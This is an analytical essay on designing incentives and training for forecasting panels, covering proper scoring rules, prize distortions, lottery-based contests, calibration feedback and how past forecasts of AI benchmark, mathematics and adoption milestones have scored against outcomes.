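Suppose an organiser collects quartiles, sets a cut-off at year 10 and pays $150 minus $10 for every year of quantile loss. The three quantile losses can then total at most 15 years, so nobody owes money. If the event comes in year 3, A earns $130, B earns $137.50 and C earns $82.50. Without a cut-off, one very late event could cost a forecaster more than the whole fee. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no organiser can promise non-negative payments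 under an unbounded rule such as the log score. Rounding negative payments up to zero doesn't help, because protecting forecasters from their worst losses encourages riskier reports.

Bonuses for passing a threshold are not linear either. Suppose the organiser pays $100 to anyone whose Brier score on a question is below 0.05. A forecaster who thinks the event is 70% likely and says so never gets the bonus, because their score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If they say 80% instead, they can expect to get it 70% of the time.

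Linear payments reward honesty, but small errors cost forecasters little. If A gives year 4 instead of year 2 as the 25% date, the expected loss rises by 0.27 years, or $2.70. Few people would spend an hour on research to avoid that, so an organiser who wants careful work also has to pay forecasters for their time.

### What a first prize rewards

Most competitions pay only the top few forecasters. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small ones and is easier to administer. But it changes what forecasters should report, because the forecast with the best expected score may not be the one most likely to win.

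In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes 90%. If both are honest, the first gets the better score only when the event does not happen, so they expect to win 20% of the time. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. Lichtendahl and Winkler show in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

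An excellent forecaster may have no chance of winning a competition. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 50% and three people who report 50%, 90% and 10%. The person who reports 50% is exactly right but always loses, either to the person who reports 90% if the event happens or to the person who reports 10% if it doesn't.

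When forecasters predict dates, the best strategy for winning depends on what the others report. Suppose the lowest sum of quantile scores wins, there is no cut-off, and A knows what B and C have reported. By honestly reporting quartiles of 2, 4 and 8 years, A wins if the event comes between about year 3.8 and year 8.6, which A considers 30% likely. If A instead reports 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 years, each just later than B's, the winning range is about year 2.2 to year 6.7, which A considers 42% likely. A therefore has a better chance of winning by nearly copying B, even though A thinks B's dates are far too early.

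People do play this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The incentive to distort is weaker when a contest has more questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament on continuous quantities, with about 30 other participants, prizes for the top three and the scoring rule Metaculus used at the time. A forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the 10% or so expected of an average forecaster. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised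 it to 17.3%, though the last increase is small enough to be simulation noise. After roughly ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

### A lottery that keeps forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can be strictly honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. With n forecasters and a score S between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier loss, forecaster i wins with probability

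1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − the average score of the other forecasters).

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. As with Metaculus' Peer score, subtracting the other forecasters' average doesn't change which report is best, so forecasters have the best chance of winning when they report honestly. In the two-person example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

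When there are several questions, the organiser averages each forecaster's probability of winning across them. Forecasters still maximise their chance of winning only by reporting honestly, however closely the questions are related, and the most accurate forecaster has a better chance than anyone else. But nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of forecasters, so even a perfect forecaster in a contest of 100 people has at most a 2% chance of winning.

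A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. This version encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters think the questions' outcomes are independent, and the outcomes of questions about AI rarely are.

It also needs many questions. Frongillo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number needed to pick a forecaster whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. For 100 forecasters and 95% reliability, their formula gives about 440,000 questions, compared with about 1,500 if everyone were honest and the highest score won. Both figures cover the worst case, so real contests could need fewer, but *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) finds that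 correlation between events raises the number needed. The 2021 paper also describes a contest that needs far fewer questions because it accepts nearly honest reports. This contest limits how much a small change in a report can affect the chance of winning.

Either lottery works with any bounded proper score, including quantile scores with a cut-off. But forecasters may value being known as the winner more than the money. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous in that case, though the organiser might then have to offer larger prizes. For a panel of a few dozen people, paying everyone in proportion to their score is simpler.

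### Flaws on real platforms

Sempere and Lawsen also found problems that do not depend on prizes. In 2021 Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days until a question resolved. An early resolution therefore gave the first few days far more weight than they would otherwise have had. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". For the first two weeks, a report of p has an expected loss of

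0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

apart from the later forecasts, which can safely be 0%. The best report is 74%, even though the forecaster believes 10%. Metaculus' rule of averaging over the whole scheduled period avoids this.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during the intelligence agencies' tournament that first made its methods known, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The site its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

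Average scores also encourage people to avoid hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest answer would, in expectation, worsen their average. Adding up scores relative to the crowd instead encourages people to answer everything. The crowd's average forecast scores better than the typical member's, so forecasters gain by copying it on every question, including those they know nothing about. Requiring everyone to answer the same questions removes the incentive to skip hard ones. For people who skip questions anyway, Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in the crowd's median.

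Ranking people against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes leaderboards that rank forecasters by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, so a comment that helps others can lower its author's rank. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he had commented less over time because sharing put him at a disadvantage. An organiser who wants both forecasts and the reasoning behind them can pay a group for its joint accuracy, which gives members an incentive to help each other.

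### Risk aversion and the binarised scoring rule

Most people dislike risk, and this distorts their reports even when the payment is linear in the score. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely and is paid $100 × (1 − Brier loss) receives $96 for an honest report if the event happens and $36 if it does not. If the forecaster values money by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, the best report is about 74%, because the lower report raises the payment if the event does not happen. With the $150 scheme for quartiles, A would move the median and the 75% date later, since A loses most when the event comes late.

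*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) introduced the *binarised scoring rule*, in which a forecaster's loss determines their chance of winning a prize instead of the amount they are paid. The organiser draws a random number and pays a fixed prize if the forecaster's loss is below it, and a smaller prize or nothing otherwise. Because there are only two possible payments, everyone who prefers the larger one should maximise their chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. For quartiles with a cut-off at year 10, the organiser could divide the total loss by 15 and compare the result with a random number between 0 and 1. If the event happened in year 3, A would have an 87% chance of winning, B 92% and C 55%.

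In the laboratory, people do not respond as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and then asked them to report that chance. The right answer was the number the students had just read. They could win $8 under the binarised rule, with these odds when the chance of red was 80%:

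| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

*Belief Elicitation*, a 2020 working paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, compared groups of students who were told different things about their odds of winning. One group saw the odds for each possible report. More than 40% of its reports were false, and these tended to be too close to 50%. Only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Another group learned only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, and they made far fewer errors, with no lean in either direction. A third group learned the odds gradually from feedback after each round. Their false reports were rare at first but became as common as the first group's.

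The table shows why people may lean towards 50%. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises it by 15 points if the urn turns out to be blue. This may appeal to people who want some protection against the less likely outcome, or who have trouble combining the two columns. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that combined the columns, the lean towards 50% disappeared, although false reports remained common.

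*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the bias, but it reanalysed the original data and did not test new people. The original experiment also asked students to repeat a known probability, which is a different task from forming a belief about AI. Still, the bias is a reason for caution with elaborate payment rules. Another is that rules with better theoretical properties did not always produce better data than simply asking in an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

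Organisers can still publish the exact scoring formula in advance for anyone who wants to check it. On the form itself, they can just explain that an honest answer gives the best expected result. A table of payoffs next to each question is probably a mistake.

### How LEAP pays its panel

LEAP combines flat fees with prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues pay experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, so experts earned about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. The fees evidently reflect how hard each group is to recruit, since superforecasters spend about twice as long as experts on each survey for half the pay.

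A flat fee doesn't distort anyone's forecast, but it also pays people who rush through the form. Murphy and colleagues therefore removed participants who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and under 10 words per explanation, which excluded 2 experts and 35 members of the public. They also award prizes for the best written explanations, as judged by people and language models, and keep the criteria secret so that nobody can tailor an explanation to them.

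Two of LEAP's rules avoid problems that Sempere and Lawsen describe. Answering a question never lowers anyone's chance of a prize, so the prizes give forecasters no reason to skip hard ones. Late joiners can win in proportion to the share of questions they answer. Some panelists still skip questions because they have inside information, which may be unavoidable but removes some of the best-informed forecasts. The accuracy prizes are harder to judge without the full method for combining scores across questions. If only the top few win them, forecasters again have an incentive to gamble.

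### Payments that come late or become worthless

At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 paid in 25 years is worth about $30 today. If every payment comes on the same date, discounting weakens the forecaster's incentive but doesn't change which report is best.

Paying at resolution is worse, because a date question can resolve "yes" earlier than it can resolve "no". Suppose a forecaster believes that a capability has a 40% chance of arriving by a deadline 25 years away, and that if it does arrive, it will be in about 5 years. The reward for a correct "yes" then comes 20 years sooner than the reward for a correct "no". With a 5% discount rate and a payment based on the Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting 64%. Sempere and Lawsen found a forecaster who openly reasoned like this about an antitrust question. He noted that a "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" would probably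 take five years, by which time he wouldn't care about his score. Holding all payments until the deadline fixes the distortion, but few people will work hard for money that far away.

The payment could also become worthless if advanced AI led to a catastrophe, or to such abundance that nobody needed money. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of arrival, and thinks there is an even chance that the money would be worthless in that case, does best by reporting 25%. Neither a single payment date nor a lottery helps with this. The organiser could pay in advance and ask for money back from forecasters who turn out to be wrong, but collecting it decades later would be difficult. The practical options are to pay a flat fee for answers about distant events, to reward agreement with another skilled group, or to attach prizes only to questions that resolve within a year or two.

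### Instruction, practice and feedback

Training can mean teaching people rules for forecasting, letting them practise, or showing them how their earlier forecasts scored. Programmes often combine all three, which makes it hard to tell what worked.

The classic study of feedback is *Training for Calibration* by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980). Participants gave probabilities for their answers to general-knowledge questions in 11 sessions of 200 questions each, and received detailed feedback on their calibration after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions found the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to some related tasks but not to two others. So a single round of feedback on about 200 answers may be enough to correct a large bias.

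Feedback on calibration and instruction in a subject improve different skills. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, by Eric Stone and Ryan Opel (2000), compared the two in judgments about art history. Feedback on performance improved people's calibration but did not help them tell true statements from false ones. Instruction in art history helped people tell true statements from false ones but made them more overconfident. A briefing on recent AI research could likewise leave panelists with better-informed forecasts whose ranges are too narrow.

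The best evidence on instruction comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began in 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training or to none, and to work alone or in teams. Probability training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Both this training and working in a team improved calibration and the ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

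*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training over four years. Each year, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's, which would improve an average score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. This is a modest gain, but it took less than an hour of training. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, the difference reflects instruction and not talent. People who practised more were also more accurate, but they had chosen how much to practise, so some of that difference may come from motivation.

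A later analysis of the same tournament, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), found little overconfidence left to correct, about 3 percentage points overall and about 1 point for trained forecasters in teams. The forecasters mostly answered yes/no questions that resolved within months. None of these studies trained people to give quartiles for dates.

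### A programme for AI dates

An organiser can adapt these methods to AI by giving an hour of instruction and then running batches of about 20 questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months. Questions that resolve sooner mostly test whether people have read the news, and feedback on questions that resolve later arrives too late to be useful.

The batch should mix questions about the date of an event, such as the first score above a threshold on a named benchmark, with questions about a quantity on a fixed date, such as the best score by the end of next year. The second kind is useful because it has an answer however fast or slow progress is. For date questions, the organiser should look for events with a median forecast about a year away. If the median is 4 years, as it is for A, a two-year question tests only the 25% date.

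Forecasters give quartiles and a short explanation, and revise them on set dates, perhaps every three months. The organiser keeps every version. After the batch resolves, each forecaster gets a calibration chart and a score relative to a simple benchmark, such as the continuation of a past trend. The chart shows how many outcomes fell below the 25% value, in each of the two middle ranges, and above the 75% value. With 20 questions, a calibrated forecaster expects five outcomes in each range, and would see nine or more below the 25% values only about 4% of the time. Forecasters can then apply what they learned when they revise their forecasts on open questions, before the next batch begins.

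### How slowly feedback informs

Even a full batch says little about one person. With n independent questions, the share of outcomes between a calibrated forecaster's 25% and 75% values has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), which for 20 questions is 11 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that:

| Independent questions | Margin around 50% coverage |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points |
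| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |

A calibrated forecaster who gives 50% ranges on 20 questions could easily see anywhere from 6 to 14 outcomes fall inside them. A badly overconfident forecaster, whose ranges contain only 30% of outcomes in the long run, would get 5 or fewer inside, and so look clearly overconfident, only 42% of the time. With 100 questions, the same test detects the overconfidence about 98% of the time.

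Forecasters who answer 20 AI questions a year need five years to reach 100, and correlation between the questions means they need even longer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered 200 questions in one session. It therefore makes sense to start with a few hundred practice questions whose answers are already known, such as the dates of past inventions, and to use the AI batches to check whether what forecasters learn carries over. After one batch, forecasters should adjust their ranges only part of the way, or they will mostly be reacting to luck.

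Identifying the best forecasters takes many people as well as many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament designers to start with thousands of forecasters if they have the resources. A panel of 50 AI experts who each answer 20 questions is too small for this, though a few very poor forecasters may still stand out in the scores.

### From near questions to distant ones

The main doubt about any such programme is whether skill on questions that resolve next year carries over to questions about 2050. Accuracy persists across questions of the same kind. Superforecasters chosen for one year's results in the Good Judgment Project stayed ahead in later years, and people's accuracy with quantiles was fairly stable across the surveys by Zhu and colleagues. But forecasting a benchmark score ten months ahead mostly requires knowing the current trend, while the harder problem for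 2050 is judging whether that trend will continue. It is also discouraging that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found limited carry-over between much more similar tasks.

Long-range forecasts with known outcomes are rare. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the subjects where expertise gave no short-run advantage. This suggests that an advantage on near questions can last, at least for subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly and rarely.

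The XPT compares short-run accuracy with long-run views about AI, and LEAP does so on a smaller scale. Murphy and colleagues compared some of their public participants' earlier accuracy scores with their forecasts about AI, and found correlations from −0.2 to 0.27. People with better records expected somewhat slower progress on questions such as AI-discovered drugs and self-driving taxis, and somewhat more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. The questions hadn't resolved, so these correlations can't show who is right. But they are so weak that choosing participants by past accuracy would barely have changed the group's forecasts.

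## How past forecasts of AI capabilities have scored

Since 2021, AI has mostly beaten people's forecasts of its benchmark scores, often by a wide margin. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on how many tasks AI would soon master, and most forecasts of how widely people will use AI can't be scored yet. How much forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress depends partly on which questions have been scored.

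### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers when 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and writing a top-forty hit, would be feasible for AI. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the median answers with what AI labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years later. He used the forecasts for five and a half years because "feasible" in the survey meant possible within a year. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, while the forecasts implied about 9.

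The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Someone who knew that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could have scored 0.21 by giving each a 31% chance. The researchers therefore got the overall pace about right and knew a little about which tasks AI would achieve first. AI progressed faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

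Levermore also rescored the forecasts with every date moved later or earlier. Moving the dates later by a factor of 1.2 gives a score of 0.25, and moving them earlier by the same factor gives 0.21. A factor of 1.5 gives 0.26 in one direction and 0.27 in the other, but his summary and main text differ on which is which.

These comparisons overstate how well the original dates scored, because Levermore rounded probabilities between two stated dates down to the earlier date's figure. If the median answers were 10% by year 3 and 50% by year 10, he used 10% for year 5.5, where a smooth curve would give about 26%. When a 50% date moves from year 5 to year 6, the rounded forecast for year 5.5 drops from 50% to 10%, though the researchers' opinion has hardly changed. The rulings were also partly subjective, and labs may have had capabilities they hadn't disclosed.

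The survey's ten-year horizon passed in August 2026, but nobody seems to have published a new scoring. One would be worth doing because it could show which question format is more accurate. For a top-forty hit, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said ten years, while those asked for the chance within ten years said 27.5%.

### Metaculus' mixed collection

In 2023 Metaculus scored all the resolved questions in its AI categories, 64 of them yes/no and 88 with a numerical range of answers. It rescaled every numerical range to run from 0 to 1. Lower is better in both columns:

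| Forecast | Brier score, yes/no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to users with good records and made the combined forecast more extreme. The baseline was 50% for yes/no questions and a flat distribution for the others.

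Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on numerical questions than on yes/no questions. The Community Prediction beat the baseline by 44% on numerical questions and by 17% on yes/no questions. But the numerical baseline is a flat distribution over a range the question writer chooses, so it can be very easy to beat. If everyone expects a value between 40 and 60 and the range runs from 0 to 100, any sensible forecast will beat it. A Metaculus researcher noted in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst.

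The yes/no score of 0.207 is consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. In a simulation by Metaculus, a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. Many of the questions also concerned AI laws, company strategy or funding rather than capabilities.

### Benchmark scores on a fixed date

Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date are a better test of whether people underestimate AI progress, because they avoid the selection effects of questions that ask when a capability will arrive.

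The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began such a test in 2021 by commissioning forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting company. The best known were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the first year's results fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. He and the experts he talked to had also expected less progress.

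Steinhardt added his forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, to be scored a year later. Sarma and colleagues report that he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt already knew how badly the first year's forecasts had done, so this result doesn't show that machine learning expertise helps.

The XPT's forecasters also underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

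| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first three rows average 12% for superforecasters and 30% for domain experts. If these are the chances they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster would average 50% in the long run. On three independent questions, that forecaster would have less than a 1% chance of averaging 12% or lower, and about a 12% chance of averaging 30% or lower. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about these benchmarks, but the evidence against the domain experts is weak. The three scores are correlated, which makes the evidence weaker in both cases.

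LEAP's first benchmark forecasts are also proving too low so far. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, at least 19 percentage points above the median forecast.

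That jump looks less dramatic as a count of problems solved. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A score based on 15 problems can change a lot by chance, so forecasters should give wider ranges.

LEAP's question about FrontierMath scores is still open. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030, up from 19% at the time of the survey, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. The experts' 75% looks much too low, since the question covers the benchmark's three easier tiers and AI proved two of the most famous conjectures in mathematics in 2026.

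### Forecasts of dates

For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year AI would reach gold level. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen as early as it did, so the result fell outside their central 90% range, but it was just inside the domain experts' range.

The same tournament asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge quickly. Hadshar gives the medians and 90% ranges:

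| Group | Forecasters | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| Domain experts | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

If all four criteria are met before 2029, the date will be outside both ranges. But even a very early date would be weak evidence about the domain experts' calibration, because their figures come from only nine people and their range covers 71 years.

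LEAP asked forecasters both how long METR's time horizon would be by a given date and when it would reach a given length. The median expert forecast that the longest task AI could complete would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At this rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the horizon would reach 8 hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

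The median expert's two answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply, to about one doubling every two and a half to three years. Some experts may expect that. Others may have followed the recent trend when asked about the end of the year and relied on a vaguer sense of difficulty when asked for a date. An organiser can find out which explanation applies by showing experts what their two answers imply together.

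ForecastBench compares AI models' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median date LEAP's panel gave for AI beating superforecasters was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July 2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

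These forecasts may still prove right, since the finding is only that the models have matched superforecasters, not that they have beaten them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even that, and points out that professional forecasters still lead the models in Metaculus' quarterly contests. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer. If the models have caught up, linear extrapolation predicted it well. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in the models' scores and estimated that they would catch up in about a year.

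### Two solved problems that may not count yet

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On a straight line between the last two points, the probability reaches 50% in 2038.

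AI had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of November 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, building on a strategy from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's Claude model. Specialists in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

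The capability therefore arrived about a year after the survey, before the median expert's 10% date. But Murphy and colleagues resolve LEAP's question by reports of a solution, not by the capability date. The answer is "No" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who say that AI helped substantially. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable.

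The institute awards a prize only after a proof has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the result, so neither proof can win a prize before late 2028. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that OpenAI does not intend to seek one. But LEAP's wording requires only a report of a solution, which the institute could issue sooner. In early December 2026 the institute's president called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance" but had not decided about the prize. The LEAP organisers may have to rule on how formal a report must be.

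Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule before he answered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that it let him put the chance for 2027 close to zero. These are the possible Brier scores for his forecasts and the median expert's:

| Deadline | Median expert | Score if "Yes" | Score if "No" | Mayland | Score if "Yes" | Score if "No" |
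|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

All three rows would be "Yes" if they were scored on when AI reached the capability. Under LEAP's criteria, the first could easily be "No". Mayland's 2%, which was mostly a forecast of the institute's procedures, would then get an almost perfect score even though AI had solved two problems by the date in that row.

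Many experts with low forecasts also cited the two-year rule, so their answers for 2027 and 2030 are poor evidence of what they thought AI could do. The rule matters much less for 2040. A quarter of experts gave a probability of 30% or less even for that date, and most of them probably did underestimate AI's mathematical ability. Experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. A rival company was the first to solve one, 20 months after his remark.

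Metaculus has two related questions with different criteria. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) doesn't depend on timing in the same way. In late 2025, its 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance of "Yes". If it resolves "Yes" on the Navier–Stokes proof, the 38% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.38. LEAP's forecast of 10% by 2027 would get a much worse score of 0.81 if that question also resolves "Yes".

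### Capabilities and adoption

Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may still overestimate how soon people will use it. The XPT's participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and experts' was 0.60 million. These results are a reason not to assume that forecasters underestimate all new technology, particularly where progress requires factories and equipment.

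LEAP's adoption questions mostly resolve in 2027 or later. Self-driving vehicles provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, a 27-fold increase in three years. Mayland expected 2.2%, or about one doubling a year, because he thought regulation and manufacturing would hold the companies back. The two forecasts for 2030 are much closer, at 20% and 17.3%.

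Another adoption question shows how a revised baseline can complicate scoring. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030, a ninefold increase. A later version of LEAP's source paper estimated the baseline at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A ninefold increase from that midpoint would be 37%. If the 2030 result is well above 18%, experts may have underestimated the growth in adoption or started from too low a baseline. Organisers can reduce this problem by fixing the data source and method in advance, and by asking forecasters for the growth as well as the final level.

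### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Across these questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, although the experts did better on AI. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

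Neither rule would necessarily have predicted AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says they did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast for MATH. The comparison is more useful as a reason to score every panel against a simple benchmark. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend either.

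The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on short-run questions may be a poor guide to judgment on long-run ones. 38 questions may also be too few to measure one person's skill precisely, and the resulting noise in the accuracy scores would push any correlation towards zero. Either way, the results don't support giving more weight to the long-run views of the XPT's most accurate participants.

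More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. Both groups will score very badly if the answer is yes. If it is no, their scores will barely differ.

### How much of the lateness is real

The clearest evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress comes from Steinhardt's contests and the XPT's three questions about benchmark scores, because those questions had fixed dates. The Olympiad result is weaker evidence because it comes from a date question that resolved early, as did most of the resolved Metaculus date questions discussed earlier.

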